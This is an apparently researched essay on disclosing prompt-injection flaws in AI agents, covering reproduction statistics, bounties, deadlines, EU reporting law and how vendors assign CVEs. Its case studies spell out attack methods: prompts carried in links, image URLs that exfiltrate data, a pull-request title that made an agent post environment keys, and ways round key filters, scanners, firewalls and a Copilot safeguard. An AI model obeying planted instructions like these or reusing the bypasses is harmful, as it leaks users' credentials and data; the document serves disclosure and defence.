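| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 32–88 |
| ReLeak, generated documents | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 83–105 |
| ReLeak, images fetched by Bing | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 87–109 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 90–150 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 135 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | 230–260 |

The consumer flaws took longest, but eight cases are too few to show that Microsoft gives consumer products a lower priority. CoSnitch also combined three weaknesses, which may have taken longer to repair.

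### Reproducing an attack that sometimes fails

A vendor's analysts usually have to reproduce an attack before engineers will work on it. Repeating the same prompt injection often gives different results, so a failed test is much weaker evidence against the report than it would be for a conventional bug, which often behaves the same way every time.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the attack works one time in five, an analyst who tries it five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it work. With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%.

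An attack with a low success rate can still be serious if the attacker can keep trying. If each form submission has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who submits the form 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An analyst who tries the same attack ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time.

Some apparently random behavior has a simple cause that a careful researcher can identify in the report. In the Reprompt case, Copilot had a safeguard against sending sensitive information to outside addresses. When Varonis asked Copilot to fetch an address containing the phrase "HELLOWORLD1234!", the safeguard removed the phrase from the first request but not from the second. An analyst who tested only one request would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Varonis bypassed it with a prompt that told Copilot to make every call twice and compare the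 results.

The product may also change during the embargo. Vendors can update a hosted model, its system prompt or its filters at any time, often without telling customers. Two Varonis reports contain a possible example. According to the Reprompt report, a link with the "q" parameter ran the prompt as if the user had pressed enter. In the CoSnitch report, the same parameter only fills in the text box, and running the prompt automatically takes a second parameter. Varonis doesn't explain the difference. If Microsoft had changed how the page worked, an analyst following the older instructions would have seen them fail, even though a link with the second parameter worked.

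In its research on companies that tamper with assistants' memory, Microsoft said it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. New defences may be the reason, but so could an unrelated change to the model or too few attempts.

### What a good report contains

A report therefore needs to let analysts repeat the test under the same conditions and show how often the attack worked. For the warranty agent from earlier, a researcher might write that 18 of 50 form entries made the agent email another customer's order to an outside address. The report should also include:

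- **The complete attack:** the exact planted text, where the researcher put it, and what the user asked. For Reprompt, this also means the attacker's server responses, because most of the instructions arrived in those responses and not in the original link.
- **The conditions:** the product, model version if visible, account type, language, connected data sources, tools and settings. Exact times help the vendor find the sessions in its own logs, especially when the researcher can't see the model version.
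- **The number of attempts and successes:** failures count too, as does any change in wording between attempts.
- **A comparison:** the same test without the planted text, to show that the text caused the behaviour.
- **The loss:** invented data from an account the attacker cannot access, and a server log or received email that shows it leaving the organisation.

The number of attempts matters because a small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. If an attack succeeds in three of ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That result shows the attack can work, but it is too imprecise to predict how often it will.

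Showing what an attack can cause a victim to lose is usually more important than showing how often it succeeds. It lets the researcher answer the objection that the model only produced a strange reply, and it helps the vendor assign a CVSS score. The researcher can demonstrate the loss with invented data to avoid exposing real people's information.

A model's description of its own defences is much weaker evidence than a working exploit. Varonis found the CoSnitch parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot replied that certain parameters no longer worked, and named them. Language models often invent plausible technical details, so its answers were only a lead. Varonis then confirmed the lead by building a link that ran a prompt without the user pressing enter.

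Published reports rarely meet this standard in full. Varonis' accounts of Reprompt and CoSnitch include prompts and demonstrations of data leaving Copilot, but not the number of times the attacks succeeded. The private reports to Microsoft may have contained more.

### What bounties reward

Bounty rules affect which flaws researchers pursue and how far they take an attack before reporting it. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further, verifiable security impact. Google's bounty rules for AI products, announced in October 2025, also exclude jailbreaks but reward attacks that leak sensitive data or make a product take unauthorised actions.

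Such rules are reasonable for a programme that would otherwise receive thousands of examples of chatbots giving bad answers. Their weakness is that a vendor may reject a report that demonstrates a reliable way to control a model but no way to get data out. Another researcher could later find a way to extract the data.

ChatMate is the kind of attack that bounty rules favour. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* (2026) describes how researchers at the data-security company Rubrik hid instructions in a document. When a victim uploaded the document to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the instructions made Copilot run code that escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain such code. The attacker could then send questions to the victim's Copilot and read the answers, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

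Rubrik reported the attack in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 bounty. The CVE covers a path traversal flaw in Azure's container software, a conventional defect that lets a program reach files outside its permitted folder. HeadTopics does not say how much of the bounty was for the hidden instructions. But researchers have a clear incentive to keep looking until an injection leads to a defect of this kind, because engineers know how to repair such a defect and its harm is easy to demonstrate.

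### When several vendors have the same weakness

Similar injection flaws affect many products at once. The Hacker News published its account of Reprompt alongside reports of attacks on Gemini Enterprise, Claude for Excel, Notion AI, Slack AI and several other products. The "q" parameter is another example, as Varonis credits Tenable with earlier research on it in ChatGPT and the security company LayerX with research on it in Perplexity.

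When a flaw in a shared software library affects many vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact those that use the library and agree on a publication date, and they can all install the same corrected version. For prompt injection, there is no equivalent list of affected products and no common fix. A researcher would have to test each assistant separately, and the results might vary even between products that use the same model, because their tools and filters differ.

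Publishing one vendor's flaw can help attackers find similar flaws in other products, but waiting for every vendor could keep it private for years. Capsule published ShareLeak three months after Microsoft fixed it, on the same day as a similar attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce called the route the data took "configuration-specific", so the two vendors disagreed about what kind of problem they had and how to fix it.

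A practical compromise is to privately notify other vendors likely to be affected and give them their own publication date. The researcher can then publish the first vendor's flaw after it is fixed, leaving out details that would expose a product that is still being fixed.

### Fixes that outsiders cannot inspect

Researchers can't compare the old and new versions of a hosted agent to see what the vendor changed, as they often can with installable software. They have to repeat the attack and infer the fix from the result. The company Zenity did this after Microsoft gave no details of its fix, in a case that the Cloud Security Alliance republished.

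Random behaviour also makes this retest difficult. If an attack fails in all 20 attempts after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, again at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 consecutive failures. Even those tests cover only the wording the researcher tried.

The vendor could save the researcher much of the work of retesting a fix by saying which part of the attack it stopped. The researcher can check that an exfiltration route is closed with a few direct requests, but needs many differently worded attacks to test a retrained classifier.

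### Should researchers set a deadline?

CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally allows 90 days. If the vendor issues a fix in that time, the team usually gives users another 30 days to install it before publishing technical details.

At least five of the eight flaws in the table above would still have been unfixed at a 45-day deadline. Reprompt and CoSnitch would also have been unfixed at a 90-day deadline, and EchoLeak and two of the ReLeak attacks may have been.

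A fixed publication date gives the vendor a reason to act and stops an embargo from running indefinitely. It also protects customers when someone else may find the same flaw. Someone else could plausibly have found CoSnitch, because Varonis discovered its key parameter by chatting with a product that anyone could use. Once customers know about a flaw, they can disconnect accounts or remove an agent's email tool before the vendor has a fix.

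Vendors have two good reasons to object to a publication deadline. An attacker needs little technical skill to copy a published prompt and reword it for use on other products. A deadline may also encourage the vendor to block the reported wording and announce a fix, even though changing the product's design would protect customers better but take longer.

There is also little evidence that the longer embargoes led to actual thefts. Varonis had seen no attacks using CoSnitch, and Cato was not aware of customers affected by ReLeak. This is only modestly reassuring because the attacks are hard to detect. Varonis notes that changing Copilot's memory leaves no log entry that ordinary security tools would flag.

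The objections apply more strongly to publishing a working attack than to telling customers that a flaw exists. A sensible policy would keep a 90-day deadline for naming the affected product and explaining how customers can reduce the risk, but let the researcher withhold the exact prompt for a limited extra period if the vendor is still working on a substantial fix. Customers have nothing to install after a server-side fix, so a wait of a few days for retesting is easier to justify than ShareLeak's three months.

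### Reporting duties under EU law

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. They must also inform affected users, but the Act doesn't require them to publish each report.

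The Act covers hardware and software products and their "remote data processing", which is processing that happens on a server the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for at least one of its functions. Copilot features in installed versions of Outlook and Word plausibly qualify, because they depend on Microsoft's servers.

The Act generally leaves standalone cloud services to another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which requires certain providers to report significant incidents. A customer's browser-based agent in Copilot Studio or Agentforce would probably fall outside the Act's product rules, unless it also provided a function of a product those rules cover. Regulators may have to decide how the rules apply to assistants that people can use both in a browser and in installed applications.

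The 24-hour reporting period starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration would not start it, even for a product within the Act's scope. Without evidence of such an attack, the Act would not have required Microsoft to report EchoLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak within days, and the publication date would still have depended on what the researcher and Microsoft agreed.

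## Why do some reported flaws get no CVE?

A vendor can accept a report, pay a bounty and fix the flaw without issuing a CVE, because the vendor usually decides first whether to assign one and most of the assignment rules are recommendations. Vendors seldom explain their reasons publicly, so outsiders have to infer them from the fix, the bounty and any messages the researchers publish. Two cases from 2026 are fairly well documented: RovoBlast, a flaw in Atlassian's assistant Rovo, and Comment and Control, a set of attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

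### RovoBlast

Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds companies' internal pages. Like the Copilot pages exploited in Reprompt and SearchLeak, Rovo accepted a prompt inside a link. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how one click on such a link loaded the attacker's text into Rovo's chat and ran it with the victim's access, without a warning. The attacker didn't need to know where the victim worked, because Atlassian's site filled in the victim's organisation ID if the link left it blank.

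*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by loacker, appears on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounty programmes for companies. It gives a prompt that asked Rovo to help identify a bird in a picture. The picture's address contained a placeholder, which the prompt told Rovo to replace with the victim's data before fetching the image from the attacker's server. In a recorded demonstration, the attacker obtained a private API key (a secret code that gives programs access to a service) from a Confluence page.

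Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025. On 6 January 2026 it rated the flaw P2, the second-highest level on Bugcrowd's scale, and paid $6,000. It fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July, 246 days after receiving the report. loacker then confirmed that the links no longer worked.

The Hacker News (2026) found no CVE for RovoBlast as of 8 August, either in the two disclosures or in the National Vulnerability Database. Atlassian has given no public reason. It doesn't seem to dispute that the flaw was real, since its summary on Bugcrowd calls it an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability in Rovo". The rules recommend a CVE for flaws that someone is expected to publish, and RovoBlast appears to qualify.

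The type of attack can't explain the missing identifier, since Microsoft gave a CVE to SearchLeak, which was very similar.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes another Rovo problem that summer, an attack through an uploaded document. According to The Hacker News, the user asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets, and hidden text in the document made Rovo add ticket and page contents to a web address, then open that address. This worked even with Rovo's web search switched off, because Rovo opened the address with a separate tool. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number two days later and followed up twice. It published on 5 August after hearing nothing more.

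That flaw had no CVE as of 8 August either, but Atlassian may not have finished handling the report. A CVE record would arguably have been more useful here than for RovoBlast, because customers who had switched off web search might have thought they were protected, and they could still have restricted who used Rovo.

### Comment and Control

Software projects hosted on GitHub can use GitHub Actions to have an AI agent respond automatically when someone proposes a code change (a pull request) or files an issue. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how text in a pull request or issue could take over three such agents and make them reveal the project's keys. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped extend the attack beyond the first agent. The name is a play on "command and control", the outside servers that attackers normally use to direct hijacked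 machines, because this attack needed nothing outside GitHub.

The first agent was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws. It pasted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. It also let Claude run commands freely and gave those commands access to the environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to list the running processes along with their variables. Claude did so and posted the keys in a comment as a "security finding". Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, notes that an attacker could then have hidden the evidence by changing the title back to something like "fix typo", closing the pull request and deleting the comment.

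Google's Gemini CLI Action fell to a fake "trusted content section" in an issue, and published its own API key in a comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. A project member had to assign it the issue, so Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which people reading the issue wouldn't see. GitHub also had three protections around the agent, and each had a gap:

- A filter removed sensitive variables from the agent's command shell, but the shell could still read them from the processes around it.
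- A scanner looked for the usual prefixes of GitHub's keys, which disappeared when the agent encoded the file.
- A firewall blocked most outside sites but not GitHub, so the agent could add the file of stolen keys to a public pull request.

None of the vendors had assigned a CVE or published an advisory when Lyons reported the attacks in April 2026, and none answered her questions. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* later added Guan's description of Google's response.

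| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Vendor's view | Critical, CVSS 9.4 | Accepted the report | Known architectural limitation |
| Change | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

A vendor may pay a bounty without agreeing that there is a vulnerability. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan extracted the variable filter from Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had meant to keep those keys from the agent. It then paid $500 as a thank-you, but still called the problem a design limitation.

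Anthropic's position is harder to defend. It asked Guan whether the attack could steal credentials, and when he showed that it could, Anthropic raised its own severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. One test for assigning a CVE is whether the flaw does significant harm, and a company can't easily deny such harm after scoring the flaw 9.4.

However, Anthropic probably couldn't have assigned the identifier itself. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) dates the company's designation as a CNA to 28 July 2026. Anthropic could have requested an identifier from another CNA, as vendors without their own often do. GitHub and Google had their own CNAs and could assign identifiers themselves.

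### Two CVEs in June

Claude Code and Gemini CLI both received CVEs in June 2026. These CVEs don't fill the gap Guan complained about, because they cover different flaws, but they show what kind of flaw got an identifier.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally needs permission to read pages from a website, but Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where people publish AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including those an attacker controlled. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker could plant text that made Claude request certain files, then read stolen data from the counters. For instance, the attacker might publish a separate model for each possible character in each position of a password and check which counters had gone up.

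The record lists planted text only as a precondition for the attack. It identifies the flaw as an overly broad list of approved sites, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163. The CVSS 4.0 score is 6.0 (medium). GitHub's CNA assigned the CVE identifier, which is consistent with Anthropic not yet having its own CNA.

eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) connects this CVE to a much more serious demonstration by the security company Novee. Its researchers planted text in a GitHub issue, ran code through Claude Code and stole credentials. Anthropic released several patches during the disclosure process before the CVE appeared. The record itself describes only the leak through Hugging Face.

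Google's CVE has even less to do with model behaviour. CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes a malicious settings file that could let an attacker run commands on the host machine before the agent's sandbox started, without having to persuade the model of anything. Google gave the flaw the maximum CVSS 4.0 score of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a CVSS 3 score of 7.8.

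The CVE record for the gemini-cli flaw appeared two months after the flaw became public. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2026) gives 24 April as the disclosure date and listed no CVE when it was published three days later. A missing CVE on the day of publication is therefore weak evidence that a vendor has refused one, and Atlassian could still issue one for RovoBlast.

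Snyk's entry also mentions a second weakness, in how Gemini CLI limited the commands its agent could run without approval. This is the weakness an injected instruction could have exploited, but the CVE record's description omits it. Google may have thought the settings file covered the important risk, but it hasn't said so.

### Does it matter where the fault lies?

These cases suggest that vendors assign CVEs more readily when the fault lies in ordinary code around the model. Google's two flaws are the best test of this because they affected the same GitHub Action. Google changed the prompt and published no CVE for the flaw that let text in an issue manipulate the model. For the other, in which a file ran commands through the launcher, it released a new version and assigned a CVE with the highest possible score.

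Severity could also explain Google's choice, since an attack that runs commands on the host is more serious than one that reveals an API key. But it can't explain Anthropic's, because the flaw Anthropic rated 9.4 got no CVE and the later one, rated 6.0, did. The two scores may come from different versions of CVSS, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

Across a wider set of cases, the pattern becomes less clear.

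| Flaw | Fault outside the model | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, settings file | Launcher ran an attacker's commands | Yes |
| Claude Code, Hugging Face | Approved too much of a site | Yes |
| ShareLeak | Joined form text to system instructions, according to Capsule | Yes |
| ChatMate | Let a program reach files outside its folder | Yes |
| RovoBlast | Ran a prompt from a link automatically | None by 8 August |
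| Claude Code Security Review | Gave the agent keys and unrestricted commands | None reported |
| Copilot agent on GitHub | Filtered variables from only one process | None reported |

Every flaw in the table had an identifiable fault outside the model, whether or not it received a CVE. RovoBlast is the clearest example of a flaw that had such a fault but got no CVE, because Atlassian could fix the link without changing how the model reads text. A fault in the surrounding code seems to make a CVE more likely, but vendors don't treat it as sufficient.

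The trackr.live blog post *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, about a related Claude tool, reports that two sets of findings in that tool received no CVE, even though users had to install numbered versions to get the fixes. A vendor can also reject reports of conventional bugs. The flyingpenguin post *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* lists three CVEs for flaws in which Claude Code passed unchecked text to the operating system, a classic coding error. Anthropic's disclosure programme had closed the reports of two of these flaws as informational.

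Anthropic and Google may also have become more willing to assign CVEs between late 2025 and June 2026, regardless of the type of flaw. Lyons' article had drawn attention to the missing advisories in April. These few cases, all known only because a researcher published them, aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### Nothing to install

The argument against a CVE that best fits Rovo is that customers had no patch to install. A security team that already receives more alerts than it can handle gains little from an alert about a flaw that no longer exists. The Hacker News reports that customers had nothing to install, but Atlassian hasn't given this as a reason for the lack of a CVE.

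The argument fails for the Claude and Gemini tools on GitHub, which run in the customer's own project. Many projects pin such tools, which means they stay on one version until someone changes it. Pinning is normally good practice because it prevents an unexpected update from introducing malicious code. But pinned projects also don't get fixes automatically, and Guan told Lyons he knew of users who had pinned a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that vulnerability scanners won't flag those versions without a CVE.

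Even for a hosted product, a fix doesn't undo past exposure. Rovo's link worked for at least eight months. If an attacker had copied an API key from Confluence in December, the key would still have worked after the July fix unless someone had replaced it. Neither Rovo disclosure reports a real attack, though The Hacker News cautions that this doesn't mean there were none.

I think the strongest reason to disclose a flaw in a hosted service is that customers may have been exposed before the fix, but the disclosure doesn't have to be a CVE. A direct notice from Atlassian would have reached the affected customers. A vendor that sends such a notice has a reasonable case for skipping the CVE, but that case is much weaker if it discloses nothing.

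### Documented behaviour and risky settings

Anthropic told Guan that its security reviewer was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation says to use the tool only on trusted pull requests. The strongest case against assigning a CVE is that a vendor decides what its product protects against, and customers who ignore a clear limit accept the risk. On this view, a CVE would record a misuse of the tool rather than a defect in it.

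A tool for finding security flaws in proposed code is most useful when the code comes from a stranger, but few people who install it would expect that a pull request's title could cause it to publish their keys. Anthropic also revised the warning after Guan's report, so people who had set up the tool earlier may never have seen the new wording. Similarly, GitHub knew about the limitation it described as "known", but its customers generally didn't.

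A related argument is that the danger depends on how each project configures its agent. Guan accepts that, by default, GitHub doesn't give a project's keys to agents handling pull requests from forks. The attack on Claude can work through those pull requests only if the project changes that setting. Anthropic also recommends that a project member approve outside contributions before the tool runs. Salesforce made a similar argument about PipeLeak, Capsule's attack on Agentforce, which had no CVE at disclosure.

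A vendor can reasonably blame a flaw on customer configuration if its own examples are safe, but Novee's research suggests that they weren't always. According to eSecurity Planet, the researchers attacked agents in the vendors' own GitHub projects and found that the vendors shipped similar default settings to customers. The trackr.live post says that some example files for Claude's tool let anyone on GitHub start the agent. If the vendors' own engineers chose unsafe settings, it's unreasonable to blame customers who copied them. A CVE record can state which settings make a product vulnerable, so when a flaw depends on configuration, it's better to write the record carefully than to omit it.

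### Would CVEs for prompt injection swamp the list?

An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, and a CVE for each wording would make the useful entries hard to find. None of the vendors in these cases has made this argument publicly, but the number of CVEs is already rising. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites Cisco engineer Jerry Gamblin's count of 18,247 new CVEs by mid-April, nearly 28% more than in the same period of 2025. He expected about 70,000 for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025.

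The counting rules prevent a separate CVE for each wording of an injected prompt, and the number of product flaws is small so far. VulnCheck, a vulnerability-intelligence company, searched the CVE list for "Anthropic" and found 35 records about flaws in Anthropic's tools and other companies' integrations with them. Even 350 would be only about half a percent of the records that Gamblin expected in 2026. Bugs that AI tools find in other people's software are much more likely to swamp the list than flaws in AI agents are.

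A stronger objection to assigning CVEs is that a record may be of little use to readers if the vendor can't say exactly what it changed. Microsoft's descriptions of different Copilot leaks, for example, are nearly identical. The remedy for this is to write better descriptions.

### Comparison and pressure to fix

Researchers also want CVEs so that buyers can compare vendors. But a buyer who searches for CVEs today will find several for Microsoft's Copilot and might find none for Rovo, even though both products let a link run an attacker's prompt. The buyer could conclude that Rovo is safer, when Microsoft has only published more CVEs. Vendors therefore have a reason not to assign CVEs as long as some of their competitors don't publish them.

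There is less evidence that CVEs push vendors to fix flaws. Vendors often publish the record after the fix, too late to speed it up. Anthropic released several patches for Novee's findings before any CVE existed. Atlassian took eight months to fix RovoBlast, which got no CVE, but Microsoft may have taken five to fix EchoLeak, which got one. The prospect of a public article probably puts more pressure on vendors.

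A CVE could still help when a fix is partial. Anthropic blocked the "ps" command that Guan had used, but he points out that another common command can read the same variables. Google gave Gemini new instructions but left it with the same tools. A public record would have given researchers a place to report that the problem remained, and other customers a way to find out.

The case for a CVE is strongest for the Claude and Gemini tools that customers run themselves. RovoBlast also should have received one under the rules' recommendations, though a good customer notice would have provided much of the benefit. The Copilot agent is the most debatable of the three. GitHub could fairly say that no scanner catches every encoded key, but its variable filter was built for a specific purpose and failed at it.

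### AI developers as CNAs

One proposed remedy is for more AI developers to become CNAs. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led vulnerability coordination at CISA, told a conference that AI companies should have a bigger role in the CVE Program. An official at ENISA said he would welcome them as CNAs. Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic to lead its vulnerability disclosure work, according to SecurityWeek.

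OpenAI already has a CNA, and its published policy is to assign CVEs to security issues that outsiders report if the flaw could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). An injection that leaks a customer's files would seem to qualify, but that depends largely on whether OpenAI regards the case as a security flaw or a problem with the model's behaviour. The policy doesn't cover flaws found by OpenAI's own security processes.

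Becoming a CNA lets a vendor assign CVEs faster, but the vendor may still choose not to. Google and GitHub both had the authority to assign CVEs for Comment and Control and didn't. CNA status can also make it harder for researchers to get a CVE, because the vendor gets the first decision on flaws in its own products. The three Claude Code flaws on flyingpenguin's list got CVEs even though Anthropic's programme had dismissed two of the reports. Now that Anthropic is a CNA, a researcher whose report is dismissed may have to dispute the decision to get a CVE.

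If each AI developer published its criteria for assigning CVEs to prompt injections, with examples, researchers could hold it to its own policy.

### A CNA for agentic AI

Another idea, associated with the CSAI Foundation, is a CNA that specialises in agentic AI. Its staff would see similar flaws in many products and could learn to distinguish a leak from a strange answer. They could also apply one standard to every product, which individual vendors have no reason to do.

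Its authority would be limited because Atlassian, Google and GitHub would still decide first whether to assign CVEs for their own products. It would be most useful for agents from small companies and open-source projects that have no CNA. It could also publish the guidance on prompt injection that the CVE Program's AI Working Group has so far kept in draft.

The CVE Program's pilot for "frontier AI researcher" CNAs covers flaws that AI finds in other people's software, not flaws in AI. It wouldn't have helped Guan, because he found the flaws himself and the affected companies could already assign CVEs or, in Anthropic's case, soon could.

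Under the pilot, the CVE Program tells participants not to assign a CVE if the flaw matters only in an installation that the vendor doesn't support. This condition could even work against reports like his, because Anthropic could have argued that it didn't support installations that review strangers' pull requests.

### Separate reports for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system designed for AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, and AI companies would accept a much broader range of problems than most bounty programmes do. Researchers who act in good faith would have legal protection. A shared coordination system would pass each report to everyone whose product might be affected.

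This suits Comment and Control better than the CVE system does. Guan had to file three reports, two through the bounty platform HackerOne and one with Google, and argue each one separately. A coordinator could have sent one report to all three companies and to the makers of other agents that read GitHub issues. The broader scope would also cover problems that may never qualify for a CVE, such as planted text that makes an assistant give biased advice.

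Vendors might use the new flaw-reporting system as a substitute for CVEs. Company security teams have spent years building tools and procedures around CVEs, and few would check a second list at first. If a vendor could file a data leak as an "AI flaw" instead of a vulnerability, fewer customers would hear about it. The two systems would work better together. In the case of RovoBlast, every company whose assistant accepts prompts in links could learn of the problem from a flaw report, while Atlassian's customers could learn from a CVE that their own assistant had leaked data.

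## What does a CVE record tell customers, and what can they do with it?

When a vendor assigns a CVE to a flaw in a hosted agent, customers learn which product had it and roughly how severe it was. They often don't learn how the attack worked, when the vendor fixed the flaw or what to look for in their own systems. In the ShareLeak attack, a comment on a form made a Copilot Studio agent email customer records to an attacker. ShareLeak is a good example because both Microsoft's record and press accounts of the researchers' findings are public.

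### The ShareLeak record

These are the main fields of CVE-2026-21520, the ShareLeak record that Microsoft wrote and MITRE hosts:

| Field | Entry | What a customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability | The product and the type of harm |
| Description | An unauthenticated attacker could view sensitive information over a network | The attacker needed no account |
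| Affected version | "-" | Nothing to check |
| Weakness | CWE-77, command injection | Some input acted as a command |
| Severity | CVSS 7.5, high | The same score for every customer |
| Tag | Exclusively hosted service | Nothing to install |
| Reference | Microsoft's advisory, labelled "vendor-advisory" and "patch" | Microsoft has fixed the flaw |
| CISA's assessment | No known exploitation, automatable, total technical impact | An attacker could repeat the attack at scale |

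The words "prompt", "agent" and "email" do not appear in the record. The description begins with the name of the weakness class CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorized actor), but the weakness field lists CWE-77 (command injection). CWE-200 describes the result of the attack, while CWE-77 describes a possible cause. Neither name suggests that a language model is involved.

The record also has no date for the fix. It links only to Microsoft's advisory, not to Capsule Security's explanation of the attack, which came out two weeks after the record was last updated on 1 April 2026. EchoLeak's record is more useful to customers in this respect because the CVE Program added a link to Aim Security's report.

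ShareLeak was a prompt injection, but even PointGuard AI, which specialises in AI security, seems to have misunderstood its CVE record. PointGuard AI's *Copilot Studio Leak* uses the CVE to make the valid point that AI security is "not only about prompt injection", because AI platforms also inherit ordinary cloud risks such as misconfigurations and insecure APIs. The company may have had only Microsoft's description to work from.

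### What scanners and keyword searches miss

A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a company's machines with lists of affected products and versions. It often identifies products by their CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) names, which follow a standard format. ShareLeak's record includes a CPE name for Copilot Studio, but customers don't install Copilot Studio on their machines, so an ordinary scanner finds nothing there to match with the record.

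A tool that lists a company's cloud subscriptions could match the CVE record to Copilot Studio, but no version number separates the fixed service from the vulnerable one. The tool would have to either ignore the record or report every Copilot Studio customer as affected, even years after the fix.

Records for installable software can be much more useful to customers, even when the flaw is a prompt injection. *CWE-1427*, a page in the vulnerability index of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a GitLab record from October 2026. Under certain conditions, a GitLab user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run under another user's name. GitLab listed three ranges of affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw, so a scanner can find an unpatched copy.

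A search of CVE descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss both ShareLeak and EchoLeak. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as "Ai command injection", so a search for "command injection" would find it, but would miss ShareLeak unless the search also covered the names of weakness classes.

Searching for "Copilot" finds both, but it also finds CVE-2025-59252, Microsoft's October 2025 record of a leak in Copilot for Word, which has the same title and 9.3 score as EchoLeak's record. Its description is little more than the name of CWE-77 with the product added. Customers can't tell from it whether an attacker used a planted instruction, a malformed file or something else, so it can't help them decide whether to look for suspicious documents.

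### What the hosted-service tag changes

A security team that sees the tag for exclusively hosted services knows not to spend time looking for a patch. The tag would have been useful for SearchLeak, the attack that began with a link to Copilot's search page. TechRadar told readers to "patch now", and eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* advised them to verify that Copilot was fully patched. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers had no version number to check.

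A team may wrongly treat the tag as a reason to close the alert. A company that filters out tagged records will avoid pointless patching work, but it may also miss the news that strangers could have read its data until a week earlier. The tag only shows where the product runs, so customers can't use it to decide whether to check their logs, replace passwords or restrict an agent.

Vendors can give that advice in the description. In an October 2026 record for Strands Agents Tools, a software package for building agents, Amazon told users to upgrade and to replace any credentials the affected tool could have exposed. Microsoft could have added similar advice to ShareLeak's record, such as a recommendation that customers check the email their form-reading agents had sent before 15 January.

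### CWE-74, CWE-77 and CWE-1427

Customers could get around the vague descriptions by searching for a type of weakness, but vendors put prompt injections in at least three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-74, injection | Failing to neutralise special elements in data passed to another component | EchoLeak |
| CWE-77, command injection | The same failure, where the data becomes part of a command | ShareLeak, SearchLeak |
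| CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting | Building a prompt so that the model can't distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions | GitLab's flaws |

CWE-74 is the broadest of the three and also covers SQL injection and attacks that insert code into web pages. CWE-77 is a subtype of CWE-74, and CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77. A search for CWE-74 and all its subtypes would find every flaw in the table, along with many unrelated to AI, while a search for CWE-1427 alone would find only GitLab's.

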